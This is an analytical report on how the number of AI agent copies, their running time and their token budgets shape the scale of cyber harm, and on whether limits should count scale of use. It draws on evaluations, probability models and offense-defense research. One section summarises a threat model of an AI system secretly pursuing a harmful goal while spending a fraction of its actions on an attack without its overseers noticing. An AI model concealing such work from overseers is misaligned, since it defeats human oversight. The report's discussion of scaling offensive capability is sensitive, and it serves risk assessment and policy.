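# How the Number and Running Time of AI Agents Affect the Scale of Cyber Harm, and Whether Limits Should Measure It

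## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI models can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which helps both the people who repair those systems and the people who break into them. Developers and government institutes test new models for this skill and usually report the result as one rating: a score on a set of exercises, the length of task a model can finish, or a risk level such as "High". The rating does not account for how heavily anyone uses the model, and one user may run a single copy for an afternoon while another runs thousands for weeks.

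The claim is that the harm a model can do in cyber operations depends as much on the scale of its use (how many copies run, for how long and on how much computing power) as on its rated capability. Suppose one person runs a single agent, a model that works towards a goal by itself over many steps, against a company's network for an hour. Another person runs a thousand agents, all on the same model, for thirty days. The model has the same rating in both cases, but the thousand agents work for a total of 720,000 hours. That is roughly what 360 people work in a year, though the comparison gives only the order of magnitude because an agent gets through a different amount in an hour than a person does. If the claim is right, the rating alone is a poor guide to the harm in either case.

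Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skill, makes a version of the claim in its essay *Offense at Scale*. It argues that a shortage of the experts needed for sophisticated attacks has protected most organisations until now. These experts can pursue only so many targets at once, so they pass over a software firm with 50 staff for more valuable ones. Irregular expects this protection to weaken once models do the expert steps cheaply, at which point "the question shifts from capability to volume". A blog essay, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), makes a blunter version of the claim, that security becomes a spending contest between attacker and defender in which cleverness does not help. Both essays are opinion pieces with limited evidence on this point, since Irregular does not measure volume and the blog essay rests largely on one chart from one test with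 ten attempts per model.

### Tokens, agents, copies and budgets

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word, and providers usually count and bill a model's use in tokens. Compute is an amount of computation, often measured in numerical operations, according to the policy report *Tipping the Scales* (2025). Developers use training compute to make a model. Running the finished model uses inference compute, which grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

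An agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command, until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it. This process uses a lot of text, which is measured in tokens. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives a rough scale: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

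A copy, or instance, is one of several running agents that use the same model. Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies depends only on the hardware available to run them. All copies start with the same skills and gaps, and each keeps its own record of its work unless somebody connects them. AI companies already routinely run large numbers of copies. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe described a kind of training in which developers run thousands of copies in parallel on a set of tasks, see which succeed, and adjust the model accordingly.

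A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt. It is not a reliable guide to what the attempt will cost. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* puts the cost of a single attempt of 100 million tokens at $12,500, more than 200 times the cost of AISI's most expensive run for twice the token budget. The models differ, and many of AISI's runs may have ended well below the limit. The $12,500 figure is also probably too high. It works out at $125 per million tokens, but an agent spends most of its tokens rereading earlier text, and providers tend to charge much less for that.

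Evaluators also use cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. According to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100, using about $5,000 in tokens. That is roughly $50 per success and $4 per site tried.

A user can spend a given number of tokens in two ways. Serial use puts them all into one long attempt, which gives the agent room to explore and correct its mistakes. Parallel use divides them among many shorter, simultaneous attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. How the tokens are divided can affect whether any attempt succeeds. No model that AISI tried could complete "The Last Ones", a test on a simulated company network, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 30 million tokens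 each had some chance of success. A hundred attempts of 3 million tokens would use the same total, but on AISI's evidence all of them would stop too early. A thousand agents running for a month combine serial and parallel use, and it is difficult to predict what they would achieve mainly because it is hard to work out how much each kind of use contributes.

### How evaluators rate cyber capability

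The most common rating is a score on a suite of separate tasks. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data in a deliberately weak system and the model has to retrieve it. AISI grades its tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from apprentice level (under a year) to expert level (ten years or more). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Harder suites use real software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on one of these suites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor at three of four difficulty levels, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level.

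Separate tasks don't test whether an agent can join many steps together, so AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two: a corporate network with 32 steps, called "The Last Ones", and an industrial control system with seven. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the corporate network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed that network in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

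A time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, with length measured by how long evaluators estimate a human expert would take. AISI uses a rate of 80%. It estimates, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. The measure is convenient for drawing trends, but the data behind it are limited. AISI timed real experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks last eight hours or more.

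Developers use results like these, together with expert judgement, to assign risk levels. The best known are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

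- It can find and build working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra became its first model at Critical in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, has since received the same rating. The framework's wording may change, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began revising it in August 2026.

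OpenAI's definition of High is already partly about scale. The harm OpenAI associates with High is an increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack, which is close to Irregular's worry. But the definition doesn't specify a number of copies, hours or tokens. The label depends on what a model can do, regardless of how many agents its users run.

In the tests behind these ratings, evaluators cap an agent's steps, tokens, time or spending, partly to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI notes that evaluators do not consistently publish these caps. AISI itself has used caps of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, 50 million for some of its task scores and up to 100 million on its simulated networks. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A rating therefore describes a model at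 a particular budget, so it already reflects, to a small extent, the scale of use that it appears to exclude.

### What "more harm" means

A bomb's explosive yield, the energy it releases, is much the same wherever it goes off. A cyber tool has no equivalent because its effect depends on the target. The same exploit may give an attacker access to one company's whole network and do nothing to another company that has installed a software update.

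That leaves a gap between a rating and any estimate of damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says that few published risk models explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm. It helps to split an operation's effect scale, meaning how much it does, into the number of targets it reaches, the depth of access it gains in each, its speed and its duration. Extra copies of an agent plausibly affect these to very different degrees.

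Running more copies of an agent should have its largest effect on the number of targets. Attacks on unrelated organisations need little coordination, so a user with twice as many agents can try about twice as many targets, at least until weak ones become scarce. The hacker in the IBTimes UK report worked this way.

It is less clear that more agents increase the depth of an attack. Getting from a first foothold to control of a network takes a chain of steps, many of which depend on the one before. Extra copies can retry the chain or explore different branches of it, but if no copy has the skill for a necessary step, they may all fail at the same place. A longer serial attempt or a better model seems more useful here. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, made a similar distinction in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.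 He said that attackers use AI to raise the speed and scale of ransomware attacks once they are inside a system, and that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. That is his impression, though it fits the test results on the hardest tasks.

Running more copies of an agent can speed up work that can be divided. A hundred agents can search a thousand machines for a weakness faster than one agent can, but they can't speed up a sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. Speed matters to the outcome mainly because defenders may notice and respond before a slower attack is finished.

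Duration is how long an intruder keeps access or a service stays down, which is different from how long the agents run. An agent can run for a month without lasting effect, or put a company out of action for weeks after an hour's work. Longer running time does help an attacker to persist. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked its rising cyber test scores to models that work longer on their own, which it said opens the way to brute-force attacks. Extra copies might help an attacker to regain access after a defender removes it. But how long the damage lasts also depends heavily on the victim's backups and staff, so the number of agents alone cannot determine it.

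### The factual claim and the policy claim

The claim has two parts that people often treat as one. The factual part is that scale of use drives harm, and the policy part is that limits on AI should therefore measure scale of use.

The factual part can be tested, at least in principle, by varying the number of copies and their running time while holding the model fixed, then varying the model while holding those fixed. The words "as much as" make the claim demanding, because scale of use may matter a great deal and still matter less than capability. Their relative importance probably also differs between outcomes such as the number of targets and the depth of access. Scale and capability depend on each other too, since a thousand copies of a model that cannot do any part of a task add nothing.

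The policy claim depends on the factual claim, because there would be little reason to count copies if running more of them did little to increase harm. But there are good reasons why the factual claim could be true and the policy claim false.

Defenders need scale too. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that a software maker has to use more tokens looking for its own flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. A cap that counts only tokens or agents would stop that search just as it would stop an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a related point, that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of security work for both attackers and defenders. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it has an interest in the matter. A limit on scale would therefore need some way to tell attackers from defenders, and the number of agents does not provide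 one.

It may also be impossible for anyone to observe how many agents are running and for how long. Many capable models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the model files, so anyone with the hardware can run them unobserved. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that companies can watch for malicious use of their own services but not of models that people run themselves, and that monitoring would buy "a few months at best". It also claims, without test results, that groups of small open models are already as good as the best commercial ones. The argument about monitoring does not depend on that claim, because developers cannot observe people running somewhat weaker models either. By contrast, developers can record the number of operations they use to train a model before they release it. Regulators could reasonably use that number as a legal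 trigger, called a training-compute threshold, even if they believed that scale of use predicted harm better.

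## What simple models predict about copies, time and success

The factual claim that more copies working for longer do more harm is partly a question of probability. A few simple mathematical models give an answer under stated assumptions. They leave out most of what happens in a real operation, but they show which facts about the target and the AI model determine whether extra copies help.

### Repeated attempts at one target

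Suppose that one attempt at a target succeeds with probability p, and that attempts don't affect each other. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and 22 attempts give 90%. The first attempt adds ten percentage points, the tenth adds about four and the 22nd adds about one. When p is small, reaching a 90% chance takes roughly 2.3/p attempts, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many copies to reach the same chance.

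This is the most favourable case for the idea that copies can replace skill, because it assumes every failure is bad luck. Failures often have a lasting cause, such as a target with no flaw that the model can exploit. Suppose that half of all targets are impossible for a model and that it succeeds 20% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, so a test that tries each target once can't distinguish this case from the previous one. But 22 attempts at a randomly chosen target now succeed only about 50% of the time, because they almost always work on the possible targets but never on the impossible ones. Even with a thousand attempts, the success rate would still be about 50%.

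An attempt can also prevent later ones from succeeding. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The operation ends at the first success or detection, so the total chance of success can't exceed 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third. Five attempts already reach 28%, and further copies only bring the attacker closer to the limit. Either doubling the success rate or halving the detection rate would raise the limit to one half.

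That limit assumes that the defender responds before the next attempt finishes. If 22 copies ran at once and all finished before the defender responded, the chance of at least one success would return to 90%. This is probably the best argument for running copies in parallel against a defended target, and its strength depends on how slowly the defender responds.

The same arithmetic applies to different routes into one system, as in *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. If an attacker has to get past three independent defences and has a 10% chance at each, one route works 0.1% of the time. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. A fourth defence of the same quality would cut that to about 1%, and the attacker would need about ten times as many routes to get back to 9.5%. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its numbers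 as illustrative and notes that real routes share defences, so one stolen password may open several routes and one fix may close several.

### Many targets

Each extra attempt adds less when the attacker keeps trying a single target. If the attacker instead tries n unrelated targets once each, with probability p of success on each, the expected number of successes is n × p. At a 10% success rate, a thousand targets yield 100 expected successes and two thousand yield 200. Successes keep growing in proportion until the attacker runs out of targets.

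Impossible targets reduce the yield of repeated attempts, even when the first pass gives the same average result. Suppose an attacker tries each of 1,000 targets once. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attacker succeeds against 100 targets on average. The average is also 100 if half the targets are impossible and attempts on the rest succeed 20% of the time. A second pass over the remaining 900 yields another 90 successes on average in the first case but 80 in the second, because only 400 of the 900 are possible. After 22 passes, the totals are about 900 and about 500.

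The agents in the IBTimes UK report broke into roughly one website in twelve. That rate is a fair guide to how they would do against another 1,200 similar websites, but it is of very little use for predicting the result of 1,200 attempts on one website that had already resisted them.

### How many copies of a weaker model match a stronger one

If a stronger model succeeds with probability p_s on each attempt and a weaker one with probability p_w, the number of weaker attempts that match one stronger attempt is:

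n = ln(1 − p_s) / ln(1 − p_w), rounded up

A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 9 independent attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 92, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 916. If the 10% model costs less than a ninth as much per attempt, an attacker does better to run more copies of it. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's corporate network in three of ten attempts, and the later Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. At those rates, three independent attempts by GPT-5.5 would be slightly more likely to succeed than one by Mythos Preview, but ten attempts per model are too few for this to be more than an illustration.

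No number of copies is enough when p_w is zero. The same is true when half the targets are impossible for the weaker model, because its total cannot exceed 50% and so never reaches 60%.

It is hard to tell from a short test whether a model's chance of success is zero or just small. A model with a 5% chance per attempt fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet 45 copies making one independent attempt each would have a 90% chance of at least one success. It takes 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% chance with 95% confidence, so evaluators who run ten attempts per model cannot show that a weaker model is harmless at scale.

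### Longer tasks

An agent's success rate on a long operation depends on the operation's length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. The rule fitted results from METR reasonably well. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and had timed people on the same tasks.

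In this model, an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, in the same way that radioactive atoms decay. Each agent therefore has a half-life, h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggests that this happens because long tasks consist of many steps in sequence, failure at any step ends the attempt, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

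On a task four half-lives long, one copy succeeds 1 time in 16. If copies succeed or fail independently, 36 copies give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The number of copies needed for that chance grows exponentially with the length of the task. The table gives figures for Ord's constant failure rate and for the rate he later preferred, which declines during the task.

| Task length (multiples of the length at which one copy succeeds half the time) | One copy succeeds, constant rate | Copies for 90%, constant rate | One copy succeeds, declining rate | Copies for 90%, declining rate |
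|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 9 | 35% | 6 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 36 | 20% | 11 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 589 | 9% | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,357 | 6% | 36 |

If the failure rate is constant, a better model can replace many copies. Doubling a model's half-life turns a task of four half-lives into one of two, which cuts the number of copies needed from 36 to 9. For a task of eight half-lives, the number falls from 589 to 36.

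Copies do much better if they can save progress. Suppose the four-half-life task splits into four stages of one half-life each, and the attacker can tell when a copy has finished a stage and start the next copies from there. Six attempts at each stage then give a 94% chance of finishing the whole task. Those 24 short attempts take as much running time as six full attempts, compared with the 36 full attempts needed when every copy starts from scratch. On a task of ten half-lives, seven attempts per stage are enough. They take as much running time as seven full attempts, compared with 2,357 from scratch. The saving depends on recognising success at each stage and on failed attempts doing no damage. Success is probably easy to recognise at some intrusion steps, since a password either works or it doesn't, but a failed attempt can do damage by alerting the defender.

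### How well the constant rate fits

Ord claimed only that the failure rate looked roughly constant on one set of tasks, and the fit was not exact. A constant rate implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts it at between a sixth and a quarter, so the agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

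Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant if the parameter k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and put k at about 0.6 for most of them. The right-hand columns of the table use that value. With k at 0.6, agents do better on long tasks than Ord had first thought, and an attacker needs far fewer copies.

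But the number of copies needed for a long task depends on the far end of the curve, where there is the least data. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's original one fitted about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. For a task ten times the 50% length, a typical version of METR's curve implies 25 copies, Hamilton's implies 36 and Ord's original implies 2,357. These figures are too uncertain to base a limit on.

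It is still an open question whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a success curve drawn across many tasks cannot settle this, because constant rates that differ widely between tasks would produce the same curve as a falling rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao's analysis of METR's data gives some evidence that the rate does not fall for five leading models, but it rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the evidence is weaker on METR's newer task set. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, reports a failure rate that rises with the number of steps.

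Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task give more useful evidence about the effect of adding copies. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Agents tend to solve a particular task nearly every time or hardly ever, which resembles the case in which half the targets are impossible.

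Zhao's formulas allow a rough estimate of how much this reduces an attacker's chance of success. On tasks where a single run succeeds 20% of the time, four independent runs would produce at least one success 59% of the time, but only about 31% of the time if the runs agree as often as another analysis that Zhao cites suggests. This estimate depends on Zhao's assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and none of METR's tasks involved a defender. Still, it suggests that the copy counts in the table are too low for any particular hard target, perhaps by a lot.

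### When attackers and defenders both scale up

In the models so far only the attacker adds copies. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. Their model of cyberattacks concerns the search for zero-days in a system with N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has and the defender has missed is:

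min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side invests two units of effort, the attacker ends up with 1.6 usable flaws. With five units each it has 2.5, with eight it has 1.6 again, and with ten it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Both sides search at random, so at low effort they seldom find the same flaws, and more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. At high effort the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has few left to use.

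In the model, an attacker also gains only a limited amount by scaling alone. If the defender's effort stays at five, the attacker's usable flaws rise to five and stop there, however many copies it adds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote before capable AI agents existed, but they considered automation. They note that running more copies of software is often cheap, and they treat better discovery tools as an increase in investment by both attackers and defenders. Their short-run prediction is ambiguous because more searching helps attackers at first, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. This overlap could be large if both sides run similar models.

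For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that correlated discoveries and diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. New flaws matter more, because the defender has to find them faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss the contrary view of Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching does little good. If he is right, scaling up favours the attacker. Their model is consistent with his view at low levels of effort, and they cite a later RAND study that supports his claim about rediscovery without settling it.

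The assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find is harder to justify. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that AI helps defenders only when they can turn discoveries into installed fixes. If there are ten flaws, both sides put in equal effort, and defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the attacker ends up with 1.8 usable flaws at two units of effort each, 3.75 at five, 4.8 at eight and 5 at ten. The number keeps rising, so extra effort by both sides helps the attacker throughout. In this version of the model, more effort by both sides can start to help defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find.

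Later work has mostly widened the question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes through more than forty features of cyber conflict, including the difficulty of warning of attacks and the advantage of operating persistently. Many of these have no obvious connection to how much either side spends. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* sets three conditions for an advance in AI to raise the rate of attacks significantly:

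- The advance relieves every step that currently limits the rate.
- No counter-effect, such as retaliation, holds attacks back.
- Defenders do not gain from it to the same degree.

Running more copies of an agent achieves little if a different step limits the operation. For example, if a criminal group can launder only so much money a month, a thousand more agents looking for flaws won't add much to its takings.

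### Security as a contest of token spending

Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* takes the idea of a contest in investment much further. Breunig cites AISI's report that models kept making progress on its simulated corporate network up to a budget of 100 million tokens, with no sign of diminishing returns. He adds that finding exploits is a search problem with a clear test of success, which suits repeated attempts. He concludes that security is a spending contest in which the market value of an exploit determines how much a defender has to spend. Software teams would add a "hardening" phase after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out.

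The inference goes further than the evidence, because AISI's undefended network tests whether an agent can carry out a long attack where a route is known to exist, not whether it can find unknown flaws in software that someone is trying to secure. Crosley's blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that the narrower premise, that using more tokens leads to more progress on AISI's networks, has held up on the July 2026 results. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker gains less from outspending the defender as the defender finds more of the flaws, and gains nothing once the defender has found them all.

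The programmer who blogs as antirez disputes the analogy with proof of work. In a proof-of-work system, such as the one that secures Bitcoin, every extra calculation has some chance of finding a solution, so enough work is sure to find one. He argues that repeated runs of a model on the same code take different paths at first but eventually run out of new ones, and that the limit is then the model's intelligence. A weaker model could run for ever without finding certain flaws, which means that p, in the terms used above, is zero. His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, which a model can recognise only by connecting several weaknesses. He says that the weaker models he tried sometimes reported a problem in the right place but did not understand how the parts combined. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than computing power.

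If antirez is right about many important flaws, scale does not matter as much as capability for those flaws. But his test was informal and he doesn't say how many attempts he made, so we can't tell whether the chance of success was zero or one in a thousand. He is more convincing on false alarms. A weak model that guesses will produce more wrong reports as the number of copies grows, and somebody has to check them. The formula for repeated attempts leaves out this work because it assumes that a success is easy to recognise.

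Breunig himself raises another objection, that defenders can share costs. Thousands of companies may depend on the same open-source software, and if they all pay to secure it, it is likely to be safer than anything one of them could afford to build alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe include this in their model by treating everyone with an interest in fixing a system as a single defender. At Breunig's price of $125,000 for ten attempts, a thousand companies could match an attacker's spending for $125 each. But Breunig adds that a flaw in widely used software is worth more to attackers, who will spend more to find it. If one flaw gives access to all thousand companies, the attacker's reward may grow as fast as the defenders' combined budget. Sharing helps most when one fix reaches every user quickly, which is less likely when each company has to install it and many are slow to do so.

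Faster discovery could also make each flaw less valuable. Gloudemans, in *Another possible cyberequilibrium?*, an email published on the blog Marginal Revolution, points out that attackers often want to hold a zero-day until a good moment to use it. If a defender has a 0.1% chance each day of finding and fixing a flaw, the flaw has about an 84% chance of still being usable after six months. If cheap agents raise the daily chance to 2%, that probability falls to about 3%. Gloudemans suggests that looking for flaws in most systems may stop being worthwhile.

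This works best against a government that stockpiles flaws for use in a war. It does much less against a criminal who uses a flaw the day an agent finds it, and Gloudemans concedes that ransomware and data theft are different, though he considers them less serious. An attacker with many copies could respond by using flaws immediately against many targets. A shorter useful life for flaws might therefore shift attackers from patient operations towards fast, broad ones, which gain most from extra copies.

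### How long a large attack would take

The models so far concern the chance of success. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a forum post written for a 2023 research fellowship, estimates time instead. Its subject is an advanced AI system that pursues a harmful goal of its own while appearing to do its job. The post takes the hacking groups linked to states, known as advanced persistent threats, as its model of a large attack. It estimates the human labour in such an attack and divides that by the AI system's capacity for work:

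time = W / (N × V × F)

W is the workload in hours of skilled human labour, N is the number of copies, V is how many times faster than a person each copy works, and F is the fraction of its actions that a copy can devote to the attack without its overseers noticing. The post sets W at 10,000 hours as a lower bound. In support, it roughly estimates 64,000 hours for the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers linked to the Russian state entered US government networks through a software update. That estimate assumes 200 people working full-time for eight weeks, and both the number of people and the number of weeks are guesses.

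With 100 copies working at five times human speed and devoting 1% of their actions to the attack, the formula gives 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. For ten copies at ten times human speed and the same 1%, the post mistakenly gives 100 hours. The formula gives 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, which is well outside the 1 to 100 days that the post calls feasible.

A person who deliberately directs agents at a target doesn't need to hide the work from an overseer, so F is 1. A thousand copies at human speed would then finish the 10,000 hours of work in ten hours. In thirty days they would do enough work for 72 such attacks.

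These results depend on very strong assumptions. The post assumes that copies have the skills of a human professional, so no step is beyond them, and it acknowledges that no system of the time came close. The formula also assumes that copies never fail and that they can divide the work perfectly. The results depend mostly on that last assumption. If a tenth of the workload, 1,000 hours, had to be done one step at a time, a thousand copies at human speed would need about 1,009 hours, or six weeks, where the formula gives ten hours. A million copies would save only another nine hours. Making each copy ten times faster would cut the six weeks to about four days, so the speed of each copy matters far more than the number of copies when much of the work is sequential.

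In the comments, one reader thought that 10,000 hours was too high for people. The reader argued that human workers vary enormously in productivity, that hiring well is hard, and that the best people have better options than working for a government agency or a criminal group, whereas an AI system could copy its most productive workers and drop the others almost instantly. The person who replied accepted the point and suggested that an exceptional human team might need hundreds to thousands of hours and a weak one hundreds of thousands. They put the workload at thousands of hours for a model trained specifically for hacking and tens of thousands for a general one. On those figures, specialized training cuts the time about as much as running ten times as many copies.

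## Experiments that give one agent a larger token budget

The formulas above treat a model's success rate as fixed and calculate what extra copies add. But the success rate also rises with the number of tokens an agent may use. Several groups have measured this increase by giving an agent a larger token budget, with the same model and tasks, and counting how many more tasks it finishes. These experiments test one part of the factual claim, that a single agent achieves more when it runs for longer.

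### The AISI and Irregular study

In a joint study from March 2026, AISI and Irregular each used part of their private sets of cyber tasks to test models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and reading the result. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so both used software that shortened the record of earlier work to let the agent continue.

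Evaluators had previously seen little reason to pay for such long attempts. Older models lost track of their work and recovered poorly from failures, so a larger budget mostly added cost. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

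AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%, 13 times as many as for 30%.

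Running the agent twice might reach 50% with fewer tokens. Two independent attempts at 50 million tokens, with a 30% chance each, would give a 51% chance of at least one success. But the 30% is an average over many tasks, and a second attempt adds much less if the model keeps failing the same ones.

The attempts were cheap. AISI's averaged about $10, and Irregular's cost from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few of the hardest close to $100. Evaluations are expensive because they repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

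AISI and Irregular say they ran too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. They couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, though a comparison of models with the same type of software suggests that the model matters. They tested only cyber tasks, and they note that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

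### Longer tasks and newer models

AISI followed this up in mid-2026 with tests on several kinds of task. One model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million, a sixfold increase for twenty times as many tokens. For the best current models, AISI estimates that the horizon rises from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. In May, AISI had said that its newest models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that it couldn't calculate a horizon for them.

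In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models, at a constant 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace a sixfold rise takes about a year. Roughly, then, giving this one model 20 times the tokens raised its horizon as much as a year of model development would. The newest models have improved faster than the February trend, so the same rise may now take well under a year.

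AISI found, however, that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, and that over the past year the best models' horizons grew about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Twenty times the budget does little for a model that can't recover from its mistakes. Because the value of scale depends on the model, it's hard to say in general whether scale matters as much as capability.

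*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the follow-up, found that newer models solved more of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, especially hard ones, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

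AISI also looked at how many tokens a task needs. It took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the time each takes a person with the fewest tokens any successful agent had used. The result was a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

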